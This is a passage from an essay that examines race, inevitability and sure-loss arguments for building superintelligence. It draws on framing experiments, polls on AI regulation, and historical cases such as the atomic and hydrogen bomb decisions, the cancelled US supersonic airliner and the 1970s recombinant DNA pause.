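People naturally describe a bad baseline as a sure loss. In the surgery argument, the patient will die without the operation, and in some race arguments, the country that holds back will certainly lose to its rival. If these forecasts are correct and the gamble cannot turn out worse, gambling is the right choice and needs no psychological explanation. The experiments matter when the gamble could turn out worse than the baseline, or when the baseline is less certain than the speaker claims.

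Tversky and Kahneman found that certainty makes a loss look especially bad. Most people found "a sure loss of 75 lives" worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, even though the gamble would kill 80 people on average. When both chances were ten times smaller, they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The ratio between the two chances was the same, but neither loss was certain. A speaker who rounds a 90% chance of defeat up to certainty may therefore make a gamble much more attractive than the extra ten percentage points would justify.

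People can treat a loss as certain even when it depends on something unlikely. In another version of the problem, respondents learned that the disease was dangerous only if a particular virus carried it, and that there was a 10% chance of this. If it did, they would have to choose between a sure loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. They answered as if the virus were certain to be the carrier. Tversky and Kahneman call this the "pseudocertainty effect". "If our rival builds it first, we are finished" has a similar structure, and listeners may focus so much on the outcome that they overlook how likely the rival is to build it first.

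But prospect theory doesn't always predict that people will gamble to avoid a loss. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing affects attitudes to risk differently when the outcomes are unlikely. People give too much weight to small probabilities, so they will often accept a sure loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one, as they do when they buy insurance. The disease gamble had a two-thirds chance of the worse result, whereas someone who thinks a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone may find that risk more frightening than a sure but smaller loss.

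### Outcomes that seem likely

Telling people that an outcome is inevitable might also change how much they like it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in the week before the 2000 US presidential election (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). They gave each of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University one of five invented forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a clear victory for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

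Republicans liked Bush more, and Gore less, when Bush seemed likely to win. Democrats also liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose, but there was weaker evidence that they liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win. People who supported neither party showed no clear change. Kay and colleagues think people adjust their wishes to an outcome when it matters to them and they expect to live with it. If people simply wanted to join the winning side, those without a strong preference should have been the easiest to sway.

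Their other experiment avoided some problems with the first, including the possibility that people were just following public opinion. They told 203 Stanford students that tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling, by either a large or a small amount. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it seemed more likely, and a large decrease as less desirable when it seemed less likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes.

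Despite this effect, students still greatly preferred lower tuition. They also didn't fully accept the forecasts. In a separate group, average belief that the change would happen rose only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale as the stated chance went from 20% to 80%. Neither experiment measured whether people became less willing to campaign against an outcome they disliked. Kay and colleagues mention theories that predict the opposite effect, such as the view that people want something more when it becomes harder to get.

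*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) examined how people's attitudes shift when an expected change takes effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before. Ontarians did the same with a new smoking restriction, and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. Because these were real events, Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live with or without them, and news coverage may have changed at the same time. But Laurin preregistered the plan for one of the three studies, and comparing adjacent days leaves less time for other causes to affect attitudes.

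If the same thing happens with AI, people may object strongly to a system while companies are planning it and accept it once it is in use. A company could then cite that acceptance as evidence that the objections were mistaken. But people came to accept the bottle ban and the smoking restriction, so they might also come to accept a limit on AI that they had opposed.

### The pull of the status quo

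Other experiments have found the status quo bias that Sunstein mentions in his criticism of precaution. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum and to choose among several investments, including high-risk shares and government bonds. Some read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that most of it was already in one of the investments. People chose an investment more often when the money was already there. The economists found similar behavior in real health insurance decisions, where long-serving university staff tended to keep older plans while new staff chose newer ones.

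Prospect theory can explain both this caution and the gambling in the disease problem. If people take their present situation as the reference point, any change risks losses, which count for more than equal gains. That is why many people refuse a fair bet on a coin toss. But if someone convinces them that their present situation is already a loss, they have less to protect, and a gamble may seem like a way to get back what they are losing. Describing inaction as certain death therefore weakens one of the main psychological reasons for caution.

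Status quo bias could favor either building superintelligence or not building it. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the bias favors not building it. But companies are already trying to build it, and a ban would require governments to change their policies, so the bias also favors letting the companies continue. Inevitability claims strengthen this second effect, because they make continued development seem like the normal course of events and any limit on it seem like an interruption.

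### Messages about AI

No sizeable experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether race, inevitability or sure-loss wording in messages about AI changes support for regulating or slowing it. Such an experiment would give all participants the same facts and change only the wording, for example by describing a rival's victory as either certain or possible.

The closest test of race messages is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. All respondents were told that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read that the United States must stay ahead, and others read one of two warnings that a race could lead to a catastrophic war. The message about staying ahead made little difference. The warning that quoted Elon Musk reduced support for investing in military AI, but the one that quoted Stephen Hawking had little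 effect. Since the comparison group had also read about an arms race, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of simply mentioning a race.

Its respondents also did not treat the policies as opposites. They tended to agree weakly both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. The warning that quoted Musk made people more likely to see a conflict between the two policies.

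In another experiment, in March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read different forecasts of when AI would threaten many jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read that it would happen soon were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers also asked about policies such as limits on automation, and people who expected AI soon were little more likely to want new ones. This suggests that a forecast alone may do little to raise alarm or demand for new policies, but the messages varied only the date and did not say whether anyone could prevent the change.

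More recent studies have examined related questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while warnings about human extinction had the least. This result is relevant to campaigners who present the choice as a ban or extinction, but the study compared topics of concern, not ways of describing a choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate regulations with randomly varied features. Even the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average, so support for regulation did not depend on one design.

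In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. But according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most Americans also think it very important for their country to lead. These results are compatible, because people can value leadership and still be willing to give some of it up for safety. Neither result shows how the wording of a race argument changes minds, which would require asking comparable groups the same question with and without that wording.

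### From students to leaders

Most of these experiments asked individuals to make a single hypothetical choice. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's participants could win real money, but only small amounts. Nobody can run an experiment with nuclear war or the survival of humanity at stake.

Answers to imaginary problems may not predict behavior, even when the subject is close to real life. During the coronavirus pandemic, Rachev and colleagues gave people a problem about a deadly disease and also asked whether they had done everything they could to reduce the spread of the coronavirus. The framing effect was no larger or smaller among those who said they had. The question about behavior was part of the same survey and wasn't worded in terms of gains or losses, so the result is only weak evidence about public health messages.

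*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* objects more broadly that breaking a rule of rational choice in an artificial experiment doesn't show that someone will decide badly in their normal surroundings. An official or the head of an AI laboratory usually has advisers, more than a few minutes to decide, and the power to ask for another option, so studies of how organizations generate options are more relevant to them than experiments in which the researcher fixes the options. But the disease problem gives exact probabilities, which nobody has for superintelligence, so leaders may depend more on how their advisers describe the situation.

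The experiments also compare groups of people who read different wordings, and DeKay warns against assuming that a difference between groups holds for any one person. Many participants would probably have made the same choice with either wording. So if a president or chief executive says the only alternative to building a weapon or an AI system is certain defeat, the experiments can't show whether that description caused the decision, was based on good intelligence or justified a choice already made for other reasons. Finding out requires records of what the leader knew at the time and which other options people proposed.

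## Nuclear decisions presented as having no alternative

The United States made three decisions about nuclear weapons in the 1940s: to build the atomic bomb, to use it against Japan, and to develop the hydrogen bomb. In each case, some of the people involved said, then or later, that they had no acceptable alternative. Historians have many of the memoranda these people wrote and read, now declassified, and Soviet documents that show much of what the Soviet Union, the later rival, was really doing.

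### The race with Germany

The scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. They had good reason to, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian says a British committee reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, briefed President Roosevelt on the findings that October, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead.

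But Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build a bomb, as Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious.

Roosevelt could not have known this in 1941, so it doesn't make his decision unreasonable. If he had wrongly assumed that Germany was not building a bomb, Hitler might have had the only one.

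General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to follow the advancing Allied armies and investigate German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded, correctly, that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that the Allies would not have to use their own bomb now. The officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

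Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a German bomb. He is quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* as saying that he had been unhappy there for some time but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up on a bomb, he resigned, then sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

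In an essay excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asked why the others had stayed. Their most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who had joined for the same reason as Rotblat therefore couldn't hear his argument for leaving.

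Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing about forty years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge. So the race with Germany had never been Groves's only reason for building the bomb. Many scientists found new reasons to continue when that one no longer applied, so a race argument can persuade people to start a project without establishing when they should stop.

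The Soviet project was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for another 400 people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash program, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. But the American bomb made getting one much more urgent, so the American project, which began as a race against Germany, helped start a race with the Soviet Union.

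### Bombing or invasion

In 1947 Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, defended the atomic bombings in *Harper's Magazine*. He called them "our least abhorrent choice" and wrote that, according to his advisers, invading Japan might have caused over a million American casualties. He also mentioned that the bombs had ended the fire raids and the naval blockade, but his article helped lead the public to remember the decision as a choice between bombing and invasion.

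President Truman did not have to choose between using the atomic bomb and invading Japan in August 1945. The first landing, on Kyushu, was planned for November 1, twelve weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials and scientists had already discussed other ways to end the war.

| Option | Who raised or favored it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city | James Franck and other scientists in Chicago | It might fail, and there were few bombs |
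| Promise that Japan could keep its emperor | Joseph Grew of the State Department, and Stimson | Japan's military leaders wanted more |
| Wait for the Soviet Union to attack Japan | Intelligence staff who thought it might bring surrender | It would strengthen Stalin in East Asia |
| Continue the blockade and conventional bombing | Senior navy and air force officers | It could take months and kill many more civilians |

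In June 1945, four scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government on whether to demonstrate the atomic bomb instead of using it on Japan. They reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. They had assumed that an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. They were competent to judge whether a demonstration would be technically impressive, but not whether the United States needed a demonstration or an attack at all.

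Stimson himself had wanted to offer Japan better terms. In July he drafted a warning that allowed for a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but Truman and Secretary of State James Byrnes left that passage out of the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' final demand for surrender. Japan surrendered in August after the United States implied that the emperor could stay. In his 1948 memoir, Stimson conceded that history might find that the United States had prolonged the war by not stating its position on the emperor sooner.

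Historians disagree about whether any of the alternatives would have worked. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November 1, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Robert Newman later found that the survey's interviews with Japanese leaders did not support such confidence. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender, whereas Sadao Asada gave more weight to the shock of the bombs.

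In *Downfall* (1999), Richard Frank doubts that the alternatives to the atomic bombs would have ended the war sooner or with fewer deaths. In July 1945, American codebreakers read a message in which Japan's foreign minister rejected his ambassador's advice to surrender on the sole condition that the imperial house survive. Japan's six-man war council still disagreed on terms after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. Three members would have accepted that condition alone, but the other three also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals.

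Waiting would also have led to deaths. Frank estimated that more than 100,000 civilians were dying every month in the parts of Asia that Japan occupied. If the war had continued until November, nearly 300,000 more would have died, compared with between 110,000 and 210,000 from the two atomic bombs. As in the surgery argument, the comparison should include the harm done by waiting. But the bombs prevented those deaths only if the war would otherwise have lasted that long, which historians dispute.

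Barton Bernstein concluded in 1995 that no single alternative to the atomic bomb was likely to have ended the war before November. He thought a guarantee for the emperor, Soviet entry and a continued siege very likely would have done so in combination. He also found that American leaders had not looked hard for a way to avoid using the bomb, because they saw little reason to avoid it. If he is right, "we had no alternative" was mainly a later defense of the decision. Holloway, following Bernstein, thinks that Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, and that his hope of gaining an advantage over Stalin confirmed a choice he would have made anyway.

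More documents may not settle the dispute. After Hiroshima, Stalin brought his attack forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could join it. The two bombings and the Soviet attack all came within four days, which makes it very hard to tell what each would have achieved alone.

### Six options for the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super," which uses an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen isotopes. Adding fuel makes the bomb more powerful, with no obvious limit. In October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project if necessary.

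The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse it. Instead, they recommended developing more atomic weapons for battlefield use and supported the "booster", which uses a small amount of fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

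Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They answered the objection that the Soviets might build one by arguing that an American program would not deter the attempt and that, if the Soviets used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

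The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon even more strongly but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violator's test even without inspectors, and could rely on its atomic bombs for protection in the meantime. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

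The commissioners disagreed too. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum for Truman, three advised against developing the weapon "at this time" and two preferred to approach Moscow first. The views of the advisers and the military brought the number of options to at least six.

| Option | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Start a crash program | Strauss at first, the physicist Edward Teller, Senator Brien McMahon |
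| Go ahead with determination, but without a crash program | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approach Moscow secretly, and go ahead if talks fail | Commissioners Gordon Dean and Strauss |
| Renounce the weapon if the Soviets do too | Fermi and Rabi |
| Decide against it for now, reopen negotiations and review the decision if they fail | Commissioner Henry Smyth |
| Renounce it unconditionally | Oppenheimer, Conant and four other advisers |

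Smyth argued that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean objected that announcing a decision not to build would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, alarm America's allies and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

McGeorge Bundy, who had helped Stimson write his 1947 article and later became national security adviser, described what happened next in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, to advise him. The three met as a committee only twice. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs argued in a paper they sent to Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. By January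 19 Truman thought their argument made good sense.

In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, three advisers, including Secretary of State Dean Acheson, recommended that President Truman go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When they all nodded, he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

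Everyone agreed that the Soviets could probably build the bomb, and the commissioners had already told Truman that the Soviets might do so about as quickly as the United States. But a president would have no choice only if the Soviets were also likely to build it whatever the United States did, and if the United States could not safely wait until it saw them building it.

### What delay would have risked

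Strauss believed Truman had acted just in time, and that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, it might never have had the chance to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined this claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He considered a scenario in which the United States held back in 1950, the Soviets went ahead anyway, and the Americans started a crash program only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which used some fusion.

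| Course of events | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| US holds back, most probable result | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| US holds back, worst plausible result | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's worst case, the Soviets would have been about five months ahead. He thought this lead would hardly matter, because producing a large number of usable weapons takes years after a first test. The United States would also have had far more atomic bombs, including one with a yield of 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

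Bundy found this argument persuasive technically but not politically. He thought any president who had refused to build the weapon would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets then seemed to have made a breakthrough. That harm is real, but it is different from the military defeat that Strauss predicted.

Strauss's case looked stronger while people believed the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb only about ten months after the Americans. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out that the 1953 Soviet device was really a large boosted atomic bomb. The Soviets did not test a design like the American one until 1955, three years after the United States.

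In his most probable case, York expected the Soviets to take longer because they would have had no American test to learn from. He thought they had learned from the first American superbomb test, called Mike, that a better design existed, and that they might have found clues in its fallout. Holloway reports that they did not know how powerful Mike was and weren't even sure it was thermonuclear. But York was right that American tests could help them. When the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb called Bravo on March 1, 1954, Soviet scientists concluded that an effective design must exist. As Goncharov recounts in *The Race Accelerates*, they ruled out the designs they knew would not work and found the right one within about two months. Conant and Oppenheimer had warned in 1949 that the world would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible.

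Soviet scientists began looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike, so they might have found one without Bravo. They also lost time after a government decree of November 1953 committed them to a different design, which they never tested. Without that decree, they might have succeeded before November 1955. York's "worst plausible" case is therefore not quite the worst one possible, though only a much longer Soviet lead would justify Strauss's fears.

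### Would Stalin have held back?

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program began long before Truman's decision. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces it to intelligence reports and theoretical studies in 1945. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of an American design. That June the Soviet government ordered its bomb laboratory to study whether it could build one, and within months the physicist Andrei Sakharov thought of a different design, the "Layer Cake", which became the device tested in 1953.

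In his memoirs, Sakharov dismissed the idea that the United States could have prevented this by holding back or seeking an agreement. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the program, already understood the weapon's potential and would have pressed on regardless, seeing American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. According to a summary by Amok Dispatch, a book catalogue, Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* also casts doubt on whether Stalin would have matched American restraint, given his suspicious personality.

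But Truman's announcement does seem to have affected the pace. Soviet scientists had recommended further work in June 1949, but Beria made no new administrative decisions about it until the day Truman spoke. Within four days a government committee was discussing how to speed up the program, and on February 26 the government ordered a one-megaton Layer Cake built by 1954. According to Holloway's summary, Beria explained to Stalin in a covering letter that the enemy was going to have a powerful new weapon and that the Soviet Union needed one too.

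Beria had been busy with the first atomic bomb until August, so his inaction isn't evidence that he was deliberately holding back, and he would probably have returned to the hydrogen bomb before long. Holloway's evidence therefore supports the Joint Chiefs' claim that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviets, but not the stronger claim that it would have had no effect on them. Holloway describes the Soviet attitude during the arms race as "They have this, we must have this." Because the Soviets were copying the Americans so closely, they might have moved more slowly if the Americans had done less.

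### The test ban that nobody studied

Bundy thought that Truman made the right decision on the question put to him, but that the question was too simple. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear weapon. Nobody could be sure of having such a weapon without testing it, and each country could watch for tests from outside the other's territory. The plan would therefore not have needed inspections, which Stalin would never have accepted. Both countries could have continued theoretical research, so the United States could have resumed quickly if the Soviets cheated.

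This is essentially Fermi and Rabi's pledge in more detail. The commissioners mentioned the conditional pledge in one sentence of their memorandum and attached the scientists' full report, so Bundy's claim that nobody presented Truman with such a choice is a little too strong. But there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain the idea further, and Acheson's committee received no study of it.

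Bundy blames this partly on secrecy. George Kennan, who was advising Acheson on the policy, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin. Bundy's other main explanation is polarization, which affected the hydrogen bomb's opponents as well as its supporters. On October 21 Oppenheimer thought the United States would have to explore the Super, but within ten days he opposed developing it at all. In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he confirmed that the majority had opposed the program itself and not just a crash program. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave him a good reason. The only restraint they offered Truman was unconditional renunciation, which was easy to reject.

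A ban would have had problems that Bundy does not discuss. Its drafters would have needed a rule for boosted atomic bombs, which use some fusion and which Fermi and Rabi themselves wanted to test in 1951. Detection might also have been one-sided. The Americans had already detected the first Soviet atomic test, but the Soviets had so much trouble interpreting the Mike test in 1952 that they might have doubted their ability to detect an American violation.

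The opportunity also had a deadline, because a ban could keep the weapon from being developed only if it began before the first test. Vannevar Bush saw this in early 1952 and privately urged Acheson to act before the American test that November. By then the program had so much technical and political support that Acheson would not try to change it.

### What hindsight can establish

Fermi and Rabi's written proposal is dated three months before Truman said he had no choice, which shows that he had another option but not that it would have worked. Nobody asked Stalin, so nobody knows how he would have answered. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed or that a ban would have lasted, and he thinks some thermonuclear weapons may later have helped to keep deterrence stable.

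Records show that Stimson proposed letting Japan keep its emperor, but not how Japan's war council would have voted if Truman had made that offer in July 1945. Historians can only infer that from intercepted messages, later interviews and how the council behaved in other circumstances.

An option can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. York thought the chance of keeping the superbomb out of the world was well below even, but that the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk. If the benefit of a lasting ban would have been 20 times the harm from a failed offer, making the offer would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above about 5%. Sakharov would presumably have put the chance lower than that, and anyone who expected Stalin to sign and then cheat would also count the danger of a false sense of security.

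## Technologies that were delayed or given up

The United States did not propose a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before conducting its first in 1952, so nobody knows whether a ban would have prevented the weapon's development. People did delay or give up other technologies, and those cases can be used to test the claim that nobody can stop a useful technology.

### Maas's list

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, defines technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a decision to "withhold indefinitely" from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He describes the list as preliminary and his ratings as subjective, and says many cases need much more investigation.

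The list includes cases that don't fit the definition, because nobody decided to give up something they knew they could have. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some weapons programs fit the definition better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and most of the 30 or so countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons program gave it up.

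One objection is that people abandon most technologies because they don't work or aren't profitable. Maas accepts that this explains some of his cases, but he warns that it is easy to assume afterward that an abandoned technology was never viable. He says the electric car, for example, lost its early share of the American market because buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this very implausible and thought weak batteries were a much more likely reason, since the energy batteries could store for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Both explanations could be partly right, because stronger demand would have given manufacturers more reason to improve batteries. The number of genuine cases depends on judgments about motive that historians could dispute.

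The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The group has investigated three cases on its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The list also names 11 plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

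AI Impacts finds cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, and picks promising ones. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't show how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies. Suppose further research confirmed 40 of Maas's 160 cases. If 200 technologies in total had been equally tempting, people would have resisted a fifth of them, but if 2,000 had been, they would have resisted only 2%. The number of confirmed cases could also be too low, since Maas points out that people tend to forget weapons and machines that nobody built.

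A single genuine case disproves the claim that people can never hold back a useful technology. However, one organization's decision to stop doesn't always hold back the technology. Maas's list includes the Pentagon research agency DARPA, which in the early 1990s ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think". Other people continued this work, which led to today's AI.

### The airliner that a rival built

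In 1963 a committee headed by Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended that the United States develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had already agreed to build one together, the Concorde. The American program's supporters in government and the aircraft industry combined an inevitability claim with a race argument. According to the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the supporters thought supersonic travel was the next "inevitable advance" and feared that a Soviet or Anglo-French airliner would dominate the market and damage American prestige, trade and manufacturing.

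By early 1971 the US government had spent nearly a billion dollars on a supersonic airliner that had not flown. Environmental groups objected to the noise and to possible damage to the atmosphere, while other critics thought the aircraft would lose money. In March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funds. In May it rejected an attempt to revive the project by 58 to 37 (*S.S.T. VOTE*, a wire report in The Press, 1971). The cancellation was a sacrifice, because airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft and, according to HistoryLink, 7,500 people lost their jobs.

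The British-French and Soviet rivals went ahead publicly. British planners had forecast a market for 500 long-range supersonic airliners, but only nine Concordes were sold, all to the British and French state airlines, according to a history from San José State University. *Concorde History* reports that the two governments gave those airlines another five for a nominal franc or pound. Building the production aircraft cost £654 million, of which the governments recovered £278 million. Development cost a further £1,126 million, according to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1981), so the total loss was about £1.5 billion. The Soviet airliner, the Tu-144, failed technically, according to GE Aerospace.

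The Americans who made the race argument correctly predicted that a rival would build a supersonic airliner, but they overestimated how much the United States would lose. Boeing went on selling slower, larger aircraft to airlines around the world. American restrictions also helped to make supersonic airliners less valuable. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and New York granted Concorde landing rights only after a long dispute. The country might have imposed fewer restrictions if it had had its own supersonic airliner, so Concorde's losses don't show exactly how an American version would have fared. But the oil crisis of 1973 would have made any aircraft that used a lot of fuel expensive to fly.

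The airliner was easier to give up because it was a poor investment, which partly supports the skeptics. But its weakness as an investment was much less obvious in the 1960s, when airlines were placing orders and the American, British, French and Soviet governments were all paying for development. If people can be badly wrong about the value of winning a race, they should demand evidence of that value before accepting a serious risk to win.

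Supersonic travel may also return. The Senate's decision held back American supersonic airliners for half a century, and Concorde retired in 2003, but the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025.

### A pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

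Other laboratories soon found easier ways to join DNA. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had a lot to lose because they had done some of the most advanced work in the field.

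The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months. Every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, including about 60 from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), their main difficulty was that only the experiments they feared could show whether the fear was justified. A longer pause would therefore have taught them little.

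Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference ended a pause in recombinant DNA research by agreeing on ways to make the experiments safer. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, led a session on using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, a large majority agreed that "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk, with stricter precautions at each level. It still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from the most dangerous germs.

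The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978, when experience suggested that the danger was small. A European committee drew up its own guidelines in the same period, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes, so American scientists were not alone in accepting limits.

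Scientists found the rules harder to keep than the pause. Several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, which promised large profits. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that in early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results for weeks after they discovered the mistake, though they eventually destroyed the material. The university investigated only after rumors spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

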